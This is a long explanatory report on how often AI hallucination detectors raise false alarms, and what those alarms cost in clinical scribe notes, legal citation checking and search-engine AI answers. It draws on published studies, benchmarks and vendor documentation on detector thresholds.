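In a good clinical note, the doctor condenses the conversation, translates lay words into medical ones and records normal findings in stock phrases. A detector can wrongly flag any of this as fabricated. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) measured this problem at Suki AI, another maker of AI scribes. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare 40 reference notes with transcripts of the visits. The notes came from the same public collection as the conversations in the CARE study.

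Clinicians who couldn't see the judge's verdicts initially marked 44 of the 1,878 sentences as hallucinations. Measured against their labels, the judge had a recall of 86% but a precision of 21%, which implies about 38 correct flags out of 181. An adjudicator then reviewed all 150 disagreements and often sided with the judge. This raised the number of sentences labeled as hallucinations to 102 and the judge's precision to 52%, or 57% counting eight flags that correctly identified a hallucination but gave the wrong type.

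The true precision is probably between 21% and 57%. The adjudicator could see the judge's verdicts and may have been swayed by them, so the researchers treat 57% as an upper bound. The 21% figure is probably too low, because a second clinician who relabelled ten of the notes without seeing the verdicts found more defects than the first.

After adjudication, 75 false alarms remained. Most flagged accepted clinical summarising, such as conventional wording for normal examination findings, "bilateral" in place of a plural, or a paraphrase of the patient's story. Six came from errors in the transcript, such as a nonexistent 4 mg dose of Lasix, a drug for fluid retention. Gupta and colleagues count these six as false alarms because the judge attributed speech recognition errors to the note, though a doctor would presumably still want to know about the dose.

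Normal findings are especially hard for a detector to check. A doctor may examine a patient's nerves, find nothing wrong and not mention it aloud, so a note can accurately record a normal result that appears nowhere in the transcript. If the doctor never did the examination, the same sentence is a dangerous invention. Gupta and colleagues inserted false normal findings into all 40 notes. Their judge caught every one, but two other models given the same check, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B, caught none. A stricter threshold can't separate an unspoken examination from an invented one, because only the doctor knows whether it happened.

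The wording of the question also matters. In another of their experiments, the judge looked for text in the wrong section of a note, such as a treatment plan under the patient's history. When asked simply whether anything was in the wrong section, it found all 126 misplaced sentences that the researchers had planted, but it also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes. Half of its flags on those notes concerned content that the company's rules allow in the history. When asked narrower questions about particular pairs of sections, it found 109 of the 126, and each question led it to flag between 2% and 26% of the unaltered notes.

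Part of this improvement came from more careful instructions. When both versions had equally detailed instructions, the broad question flagged 38% of the unaltered notes, while each narrow question flagged 18% on average. However, 47% of the notes got a flag from at least one narrow question. Narrow questions are therefore better for pointing a doctor to a particular sentence, but the broad question would give fewer false alarms to a hospital that wants a single alarm for the whole note.

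An alarm that goes off for any hallucination in a note is of little use. Suki's judge found at least one in 86% of 1,446 notes from real visits, so a hospital that held back every flagged note would hold back most of its notes. Counting the defects in each note was slightly more informative. Notes with more defects tended to get lower ratings from doctors, but the correlation was weak, at −0.15. Even in notes with the top rating, the judge flagged about 6% of sentences as unsupported. The judge and the doctors seem to flag different problems, since the judge flagged 4.5% of sentences in the 23 notes where doctors had specifically complained of hallucinations, compared with 8.5% in other notes with comments.

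### Checking a summary against the whole record

A hospital patient's record can contain dozens of notes, so a detector first has to find the relevant facts. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves up to 50 facts from the record for each statement in a summary. A language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. To test the system, 25 clinicians spent more than 1,600 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians on each statement.

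VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels 92.7% of the time on sentences from AI-written summaries, while the clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. Chung and colleagues conclude that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. But overall agreement is a poor measure of false alarms, because if 95 of 100 statements are supported, a program that never flags anything agrees with the labels 95% of the time.

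The clinicians agreed far less about errors. When at least one of them called a statement unsupported, agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. A two-to-one split gives 33%, because only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees, so typically one clinician objected and the other two did not. A doctor who dismisses a detector's flag may therefore agree with most colleagues, even when one of them would call the statement unsupported.

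One version of VeriFact agreed with the labels on 71% of the claims in AI-written summaries when it retrieved 5 facts per claim, and on 89% when it retrieved 50. Agreement still seemed to be rising at 50. Limiting the search to the current hospital stay made the results worse.

VeriFact's splitting step also produced some claims that the summaries never made. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of heart or lung disease or of an infection around the eye. VeriFact turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye.

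The record is also incomplete. A statement it does not address may be a hallucination, or it may be something the patient told the doctor that morning. VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things from other wards, clinics and conversations that were not in the notes it could search. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, its best agreement was about 79%. They warn that the same could happen when a doctor edits an AI draft, because the additions may be true but missing from the record. For a new patient with no earlier notes, VeriFact would mark much of the text as not addressed. Old mistakes also often stay in the record, so VeriFact can pass a statement that repeats one or flag a statement that corrects it.

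A hospital could run a detector before the doctor starts editing, when the text should contain only what its sources support. It could then check the doctor's additions only for contradictions with the record. This would avoid many flags on true new information, but it would miss the doctor's errors about anything the record doesn't mention.

### What companies disclose

Abridge runs its detector on the first draft of a note. Before the doctor sees the note, a second system corrects each flagged claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In Abridge's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro, and the software changes the drug in the draft.

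Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. These figures cover only recall. Abridge doesn't give the detector's precision, false positive rate or threshold, or say how often the second system dismisses a flag, so a hospital can't estimate how many of the flags would be false.

Abridge tries to avoid one common kind of false alarm by distinguishing reasonable inferences from questionable ones in its guidelines. For example, if a doctor and patient discuss metformin and a blood sugar test, the note may mention diabetes even if nobody said the word. But the company doesn't say which of its categories lead to a correction.

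A false alarm at this stage takes none of the doctor's time unless the second system changes a correct sentence. The doctor would then have to notice a mistake in a draft that the software has already checked. The cardiology system described earlier spoiled some correct claims this way. Abridge's second system can dismiss flags, which should reduce the damage, but the company doesn't report how many correct sentences the system changes. Doctors review every note before it enters the record and can look up the evidence behind each part of the summary.

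Suki's researchers disclose more, including the judge's precision on public notes and the labels used to calculate it. They don't publish their product's prompts or any measurement of the time doctors spend on false alarms. Their judges evaluate finished notes in the background, so the 86% figure doesn't mean doctors saw warnings on 86% of their notes.

While precision is low, running detectors in the background may be a good choice. A false alarm in monitoring interrupts nobody, and although it distorts a statistic, a hospital can correct that with a sample of human labels. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a method meant for this kind of continuous monitoring, called *MedFactEval*, in which several language models vote on whether a summary contains the key facts. Software is also much faster than people at this work. The review *Artificial Authority* cites a study in which a model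 took 22 seconds to score a summary of a patient's records, while doctors took about 10 minutes and gave similar scores.

Independent evidence on how detectors affect doctors is still scarce. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) searched four databases for work published up to July 2026 and included 21 sources. Only five were empirical, and none of the main findings it lists for those five concerns the time doctors lose to false alarms. Abridge says it gives technical support to health systems that want to run their own trials. It also cites a count of 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

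A hospital that buys a scribe can collect some of the missing figures itself. It could ask the company for a sample of drafts before and after automatic correction, and have doctors count the correct sentences that the software changed. If the scribe shows flags to doctors, the hospital could switch them off for a random half of notes, then compare how many errors remain after review and how long the reviews take in each half. It should repeat the comparison when the company changes the model that writes the notes, since in the CARE study such a change more than quadrupled the share of flagged sentences.

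## Law: checking citations, quotations and holdings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions or misstate what real ones say. By June 2026, US courts had reported on 1,058 cases of improper AI use in court filings, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A checker should in principle be able to verify a citation against court records, but many of those records are in databases that charge for access. A checker that can't find a genuine decision may report it as fake.

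### Five checks on one citation

Take the citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). It names the parties, then gives the volume (997) of a series of published decisions, the page where the decision starts (762), the page that supports the lawyer's point (767), and the court and year. A full check has five parts, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Does any decision start at that volume and page?
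2. Is it the decision between those parties?
3. Is the supporting material on page 767?
4. Does any quotation match the decision word for word?
5. Does the decision support the lawyer's point?

A citation to a real case can still misquote the decision or misstate the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) reports a New York case in which lawyers had confirmed on Lexis, a commercial legal database, that their cited cases were real but hadn't compared the quotations with the decisions. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed false quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law. A program that checks only quotations would pass the revised brief.

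### Who pays for a false alarm

A false alarm before filing makes the drafter look up a good citation again, which is quick with full access to a commercial database but can be slow without it. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the firms involved, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Another 160 cases involved people representing themselves, who often have no access to commercial databases. False alarms may therefore be hardest to dismiss for the people who most need a checker.

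After a brief is filed, the work of checking its citations falls to opponents, law clerks and judges. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* reports that the defendants in a lawsuit against Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes searched for the cited cases on the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis, the federal courts' online records and Google, and found some of them only on ChatGPT. Courts can make an offender pay for such work. One New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But when a citation turns out to be genuine, there is no offender to pay for the time an opponent spent checking it.

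Lawyers also have a growing reason to check their opponents' citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in the other side's filings, and that in at least two cases judges refused them fees or other relief. Lawyers who fear these penalties may report more citations that look doubtful, including some that are genuine.

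A false alarm would do the most harm to a filer wrongly accused of fabrication. In March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for citing non-existent cases and ordered them to pay their opponents' attorney fees and double costs, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026). Because the penalties can be that large, a filer has to answer even a baseless accusation carefully, which may be expensive.

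### The LePhantomCite benchmark

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short passages for measuring how well AI systems check legal citations. Of these, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were likely to have written any, and half of those contain planted errors. The other 300 each pair a real decision with a language model's statement of what the court held, and only 42 of those statements were right.

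The test covered 390 passages. GPT-5 could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, for up to 30 steps per passage. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Opus 4.8 with similar search tools. It caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Without search tools, GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of the errors, and 36.9% of its flags were right.

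Recall depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The decision does not exist | 100% | 100% |
| The name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 100% |
| The page is wrong | 53% | 19% |
| The quotation is altered | 95% | 79% |
| The holding is misstated | 83% | 60% |

The perfect scores for non-existent decisions probably overstate how well the systems catch them. Liu and colleagues created these errors using series of law reports that don't exist, which a model might recognise as fake without a search. A chatbot's inventions can look far more plausible. Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official ones. About a fifth of the decisions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

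Some apparent false alarms were correct. When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5's flags, they found 17 small mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs. One had written "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and another had cited volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of volume 567. The researchers relabeled these as errors.

About a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error (1,107 of 4,499), which is far more than most real drafts would have. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents, and 6.57% of its citations were to non-existent cases or had a name that didn't match the number. If each citation counts as one item, the published results imply that GPT-5 flagged about 40% of correct citations and Claude Code about 6%. For every 100 citations in a draft with GPT-5.1's error rate, the precision formula then gives:

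| Checker | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 37 | 13% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 4.1 | 6 | 41% |

This projection is rough. One citation can get separate flags for its page, quotation and holding, so GPT-5 probably flagged fewer than 40% of the correct citations. The 6.57% also leaves out wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated holdings, and precision would be higher if drafts contained many of those. Precision would be lower with a better drafting model. The best version of GPT-4o that the researchers tested got 1.23% of its citations wrong, and at that rate precision would be about 3% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Code.

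### Real decisions that a free database lacks

Gaps in databases are an important cause of these false alarms. CourtListener failed to find about 10% of the citations in the original briefs, mostly because the citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A checker that flagged everything CourtListener couldn't find would raise about ten false alarms on a brief with 100 genuine citations.

The test passages contained 132 of these citations, all of them correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 left 33 undecided and confirmed 40 from other sources. For example, CourtListener had nothing under the Westlaw number for *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished decision from 2006, but GPT-5 found another court document that cited it. Claude Code tended to search for a decision's text instead of its number, which finds more genuine cases but doesn't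 confirm that the number is right.

A lookup can fail even when the database has the decision. One brief cited the Supreme Court's *Mohawk* decision in the usual short form, giving only the volume and pages 608–09. CourtListener found nothing at page 608 because the decision starts on page 599. GPT-5 then searched for the first page and found it, but a simpler checker might have reported that the decision did not exist.

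A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "wrong". If a citation's number belongs to a different case, the citation almost certainly contains an error. If the number matches no case, how much that tells us depends on how complete the database is. Canada's free national database, CanLII, has nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a recent Canadian decision that is missing from it is probably fake. Liu and colleagues cite an Ontario tribunal that expected people to verify cases with a simple CanLII search. CourtListener's coverage of US decisions is less complete, so a case missing from it may well be real.

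Gaps in database coverage also make true warnings easier to dismiss. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them, Steven Schwartz, testified that his firm's database had limited access to federal cases, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. He assumed ChatGPT was finding a case somewhere else.

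### Fifty-four false alarms in Ukraine

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much the choice of database can change a measured hallucination rate. Four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program looked up each statute article they cited in a database of articles mentioned in court decisions, and counted any missing article as a hallucination. Using a database built from about 33,000 decisions, it counted 15% to 21% of the citations as hallucinations. Ten weeks later, using a new version built from 58 million decisions, it counted between 0.1% and 1.1% for the same answers.

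With the smaller database, the program had also flagged 54 different citations by a fifth system, Ovcharov's own legal assistant. A separate register of legislation showed that all 54 articles were real. In an answer about customs violations, for example, the assistant had cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which cover that subject. The program flagged all six because the database contained none of them.

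In the new version of the paper, Ovcharov rejects an earlier interpretation of this result, that the checker was cautious because it flagged too much but missed nothing. A cautious checker produces extra false alarms but also catches more errors, so at least some of its flags should be right. None of these flags was right, and the test could not show whether the checker had missed any invented articles. If all the citations were genuine, even random flags would all have been false alarms. Changing a threshold would not have helped, because the program recorded only whether an article was in the database.

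The larger database flagged four of 1,108 different citations. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the last one, which may have been a repealed article. Four flags are easy to check by hand, but this low rate is for a check that tests only whether an article exists, and a model can cite a real article that is irrelevant to the question.

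### Does the decision support the point?

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a real decision doesn't support the point it is cited for. Verma gave 14 model set-ups legal passages, each with the text of the cited page or decision. In some passages, Verma replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case or changed only the page number. The models caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases but only 37% to 83% of the wrong pages. They also flagged 4% to 52% of the unaltered citations.

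Models often accepted a cited page because it was on roughly the right subject. GPT-5, for instance, approved a citation to page 371 of a decision about a Trump casino as support for the rule that statements must be read in context. The page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 wrote that the page explicitly stated the rule.

Verma then told the models to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and that the page supported the specific claim. Every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more correct citations, and the size of this trade-off varied widely between models. The last column below shows the trade-off for citations in court opinions if 5% cited the wrong page.

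| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Extra false alarms per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% | About 1 |
| GPT-5 | 56% → 69% | 12% → 17% | About 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% | About 25 |

The stricter instructions are clearly worthwhile with Opus, though it still misses nearly half of the wrong pages. With Gemini, they make sense only if a wrong page does a lot of harm.

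Some flags on unaltered citations may be right, because lawyers and judges also cite cases loosely. Legal analysts who labelled small samples agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Lawyers often argue by analogy, so whether a decision supports a point can be a matter of opinion. Such a flag is a good reason to reread the decision, but it isn't strong enough evidence to accuse anyone.

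### Genuine citations under suspicion

Documented cases of a court calling a genuine decision fabricated are hard to find, but that doesn't mean it never happens. The best-known record of AI errors in court is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar. It includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so an accusation that was disproved would not normally appear in it.

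An ordinary typing error could bring an honest lawyer under suspicion. The 17 mistakes in the LePhantomCite briefs predate ChatGPT, but a judge who saw volume 587 instead of 567 today might suspect AI. Some lawyers have also made typos a less believable excuse. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers whose briefs contained non-existent cases and invented quotations, which they had defended as typos, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

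The rest of the citation can help distinguish a mistake from a fabrication. If the name, court, year and quotation all lead to the same real decision, the error is probably a wrong digit. Other errors fall between the two. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that a judge in an Oregon trademark case called one citation "totally fake" and another "almost real", because a case with that name existed in a state court but not in a federal one.

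Even when a citation is certainly fake, a judge can draw the wrong conclusion about the person who filed it. Law360's *Atty Avoids Sanctions After Adding AI Hallucinations To Brief* describes a lawyer whose brief contained AI errors. One judge suspected her of lying about how and when she had discovered them, a suspicion that a citation checker could not have confirmed or ruled out. After she supplied more evidence, a second judge accepted her account and did not punish her.

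### What courts and legal databases do

Judges have described careful manual searches. In *Berry v. Stewart*, one of the cases in Charlotin's database, a federal judge in Kansas found four problems with a citation. Its Westlaw number led to no case, and the court's filing system had no lawsuit between the named parties. The docket number had too few digits, and its initials matched no judge in the district. A gap in one database could explain the first problem but not the other three.

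Courts can also word their doubts carefully. In another case in the database, a Wisconsin appeals court wrote that four cited cases appeared to be fictitious and that, "at a minimum", it could not locate them from the citations provided. The second statement would remain true even if one of the cases were later found.

In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to the UNC Law Library. This gives the work of checking to the filers, who can usually do it with the least effort because they should already have read the cases.

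Westlaw and Lexis now put warnings on court decisions that discuss suspect citations. Westlaw calls the citations "unverified", while Lexis calls them "unverifiable" and says they may be invalid. Lexis also plans to explain what kind of error it suspects in each case. Both companies have also missed fakes, occasionally linking a fake case to the real case with the same number, so a checker must compare the names as well. In 2023, both databases briefly included the full text of a fake decision because the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* had attached it to his opinion. During that time, a checker that searched for the text could have mistaken it for a real decision.

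Automatic checkers are also available, including PelAIkan, which Charlotin developed. It is unclear how often such products flag genuine citations. A law firm or court could find out by running a checker on briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. Almost every "fabricated case" it reported would be a false alarm or a human mistake. The briefs should cite many unpublished decisions, because free databases are most likely to lack those.

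### Before filing, in a clerk's office and before a sanction

A lawyer about to file a brief should accept many false alarms. Suppose that looking up a citation takes five minutes and costs $25, and that citing an invented case would cost the lawyer $15,000. Under the cost-based rule, the lookup is worthwhile if the chance that the case is invented is above 1 in 600. If a wrong page number would cost only $250, the break-even chance is 1 in 10, so the lawyer can ignore page-number warnings that are less likely than that to be correct.

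By the rough projection above, GPT-5 would catch 1.4 more errors than Claude Code in every 100 citations and raise 31 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra error caught. The extra checking is worthwhile for the lawyer if the errors are serious. But about 1.8% of the citations that GPT-5 left unflagged would still be wrong. Most of those errors would probably be in pages, quotations or holdings, and a lawyer can find them only by reading the decisions. The appeals court that suspended the immigration lawyers said it isn't enough to confirm that an AI's citations are real and roughly on topic. A checker can help a lawyer decide which decisions to read first, but it doesn't justify leaving the others unread.

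A clerk who screens other people's briefs has less time for each one. At five minutes a flag, checking the false alarms on a brief with 100 citations would take about three hours with GPT-5 and half an hour with Claude Code. If a missed error is 20 times as bad for the court as a needless check, a flag is worth checking when its chance of being right is above 1 in 21. About 1 in 23 of GPT-5's extra flags would be right, so Claude Code would be slightly better for the clerk. The clerk could also start with cases that seem not to exist and citations that could decide the outcome, and leave doubtful page numbers for later.

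A court needs much stronger evidence before imposing a sanction. If punishing an honest filer is ten times as bad as letting an offender go, the court should be at least 91% sure, and a flag with a 41% chance of being right falls far short. Suppose a thorough search of Westlaw, Lexis and court records would find 95% of genuine decisions. If that search also finds nothing, the odds that the case is fake rise twentyfold, raising the probability from 41% to about 93%. The increase would be much smaller if the checker had already searched the same sources.

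The court can then ask the filer for a copy of the decision and an explanation. This takes an honest filer some time but lets them clear up the matter before any penalty. The court should still check the copy against the records of the court that supposedly issued it, because the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted copies of decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

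## Search: checking AI answers and labelling claims

A search engine has only moments to decide whether to show an AI answer above its links, and no doctor or lawyer reviews the answer first, whether the question is about a film's release date or a child who has swallowed bleach. But if the software withholds an answer, the user can usually still read the ordinary links, so many false alarms lead to little more than extra reading.

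### A hundred million answers a day

Suppose a search engine produces 100 million AI answers a day, 5% of which contain an error. Its detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 2% of the correct ones. That makes 4 million true flags and 1.9 million false alarms a day, a precision of 68%. This precision is higher than that of most of the detectors described so far, but there are far too many flags for people to review. At 33 seconds each, the time taken by participants who saw three source passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment, 5.9 million flags would take about 54,000 hours a day. The software therefore has to act on most flags without human review.

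Precision would also vary by subject. Suppose a million of the answers are about common medicines and 1% of those are wrong. The detector would catch 8,000 of the errors and raise 19,800 false alarms, so only 29% of its flags on medicines would be right.

The 2% rate in this example is per answer. If the detector instead flagged 2% of correct sentences, and each answer had eight sentences, about 15% of correct answers would get at least one flag. The search engine would then raise 14 million false alarms a day.

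Some human review is worthwhile because many people ask the same questions. If 50,000 people a day ask something and the detector wrongly flags the answer, one reviewer could restore it for all of them in a minute. However, that approval doesn't cover later versions of the answer. In the Munich court case described below, searches six days apart produced two differently worded AI answers about the same company.

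### What to do with a low score

The simplest response is to show only the links. The earlier cost-based rule gives very different thresholds for different questions. In the hypothetical costs below, one unit is about a minute of the user's time.

| Question | Cost of withholding a correct answer | Cost of showing a wrong one | Withhold if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did this film come out? | 1 | 2 | 33% |
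| Is my blood test result normal? | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| How do I help a choking child? | 100 | 500 | 17% |

Few detectors can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of error from a 0.3% chance, so a search engine could reasonably show no AI answers about test results. In an emergency, withholding a correct answer is also dangerous, because the user has no time to compare websites. Fixed text approved by a health authority would be better than either showing or withholding the AI answer. Withholding a wrong answer also achieves little if the top search results repeat the same error.

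Dropping only the doubtful sentence keeps more of the answer, but it can remove a condition that the rest depends on. Adding a warning keeps the whole answer and lets the user decide whether to trust the doubtful claim, but a warning on every answer is as uninformative as constant hedging.

The search engine can also mark a claim as unconfirmed. This is more accurate than calling it false when the checker has found no evidence, though readers may not understand the difference.

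### Liver tests and removed answers

In January 2026, Google stopped showing AI Overviews, the AI answers at the top of its search results, for two questions about the normal range of liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that this followed an investigation by *The Guardian*. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that the answers gave ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with abnormal results could have thought they were healthy.

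A detector that compares an answer with its sources could easily miss this fault, because the ranges may match a web page exactly and the problem is what the answer leaves out. Removing a flagged sentence about age or sex from a good answer would create the same fault.

Google removed the answers only for specific phrases, as Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes. Slightly reworded questions could still bring up an AI Overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Blocking a phrase is a crude threshold because it withholds every answer to that exact wording, including any correct ones, but no answers to other wordings. A wrong answer is equally dangerous however the user words the question, so a rule based on the question's meaning would make more sense.

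Google told *The Guardian* that it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies, but that it doesn't comment on individual removals. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many correct health answers it withholds.

### Default thresholds in commercial grounding checks

Developers who build their own search tools can buy a grounding check, which compares an answer with source texts that the developer supplies. These checks can be fast enough for live use. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives a time of less than half a second, so a chatbot can check every answer before showing it. The main products report their results in different ways:

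| Check | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud check grounding | Support score from 0 to 1 | 0.6 by default, but for attaching citations |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | One score for grounding, one for relevance | Developer sets each from 0 to 0.99 |
| Azure groundedness detection | Grounded or ungrounded, with the share of ungrounded text | None for the developer to set |
| Microsoft groundedness evaluator | Whole number from 1 to 5 | Passes at 3 by default |

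Google's support score is roughly the share of an answer's claims that the sources support, and the software normally treats each sentence as one claim. In one of Google's examples, the first sentence of an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic*, but the second gives its stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The answer scores 0.54 because the second sentence is partly wrong and so counts as wholly unsupported. A tool that deleted this sentence would also delete the correct information about Winslet.

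The default of 0.6 sets how strong the evidence must be before the software attaches a citation to a claim, not whether the answer passes. A higher setting produces fewer citations, so a tool that hides uncited sentences would hide more correct ones.

Amazon's check flags any answer that scores below the developer's threshold. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* suggests starting at 0.7, but only for conversation and reasoning on the newer Standard tier. The older Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Google's check ignores phrases such as "Here is what I found."

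AWS warns that the two tiers can score the same answer differently, so developers should retest their thresholds when they switch. They can also switch by accident, because updating the settings through Amazon's programming interface replaces the whole configuration, and leaving out the tier resets it to Classic. The threshold would still be 0.7, but the tool could start blocking many more correct answers.

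A relevance check has its own threshold. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the tool answers that London is the capital of the UK, the statement is true and matches the source, but the relevance check should block it. Blocking it is correct if the aim is a useful answer, but would be a false alarm in a count of hallucinations. AWS notes that when an answer appears word by word, the user may see all of it before the software marks it as irrelevant.

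AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* sets thresholds of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance in its example. It recommends a high threshold for customer-facing finance tools, where tolerance for errors is low. It notes that this will block more answers but gives no estimate of how many of those would be correct.

Azure's check gives a yes or no. Microsoft's *Quickstart* for a 2024 preview lists no adjustable threshold, though developers could set their own limit on the share of ungrounded text. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes medical and general settings that change the detector's sensitivity, but doesn't specify by how much. Microsoft's other check, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 5. A "Pro" version passes an answer only if everything in it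 is grounded.

Suppose an answer has ten sentences and one of them is unsupported. Google's support score would be about 0.9, so the answer would pass a threshold of 0.7. The same threshold would block a two-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence. The Pro evaluator should fail the ten-sentence answer. Amazon's score for it could be above or below 0.7, depending on the tier and the wording.

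Raising the threshold reduces false alarms in HaluGate, which scores how suspicious a phrase is, but increases them in Amazon's tool, which scores how well the source supports an answer.

The documentation for these checks gives no precision or false positive rate. A developer can compare them fairly by running each one on the same labelled set, adjusting the thresholds until each flags, say, 2% of the correct answers, and seeing which catches the most errors. A check with only a yes-or-no result has no threshold to adjust, so the developer would set the others to match its false positive rate.

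### How false labels change what people believe

A label leaves the claim visible but can make people doubt it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,159 people in the United States and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. They saw the headlines alone, with a fact-check from ChatGPT 3.5, with a button that revealed this fact-check, or with fact-checks written by people.

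The researchers had asked ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true. They sorted its replies as follows:

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT flagged 90% of the false headlines and 20% of the true ones in a set where half were false, so its precision (the share of flagged headlines that were false) was 82%. If only 5% of the headlines in someone's feed were false, precision at the same rates would be 19%.

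Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had judged false was about 13 percentage points lower than in the group that saw no fact-checks. But DeVerna and colleagues report no significant drop in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT had judged correctly. Overall, people who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were 4.5 points worse at telling true headlines from false ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

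ChatGPT's unsure answers also did harm. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took "it is possible" as mild support. Two headlines are too few to establish this effect, but a search engine should test an "unconfirmed" label on readers before relying on it.

Fact-checks written by people improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in the true ones. These fact-checks gave a clear and correct verdict on every headline, so their accuracy may explain the result better than the fact that people wrote them. The researchers also added the group that saw these fact-checks about a year after the other groups.

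ChatGPT's accuracy depends on how one counts its unsure replies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts them as wrong and gets an accuracy of 52%. Leaving them out raises the accuracy to 84%, because ChatGPT correctly judged 21 of the 25 headlines on which it took a position.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and it had no access to web search in this experiment. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a newer test with a live chatbot and headlines from the previous six months. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the chatbot helped people judge headlines, though its wrong verdicts still swayed them. The paper suggests that web search, newer headlines and a real conversation instead of screenshots may explain the difference, but all three changed at once.

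In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to check claims. The workers were faster with a language model's explanations than with a search engine, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Better checkers should therefore help people more on average, but each remaining false alarm can still mislead them.

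### News that a checker doesn't know about

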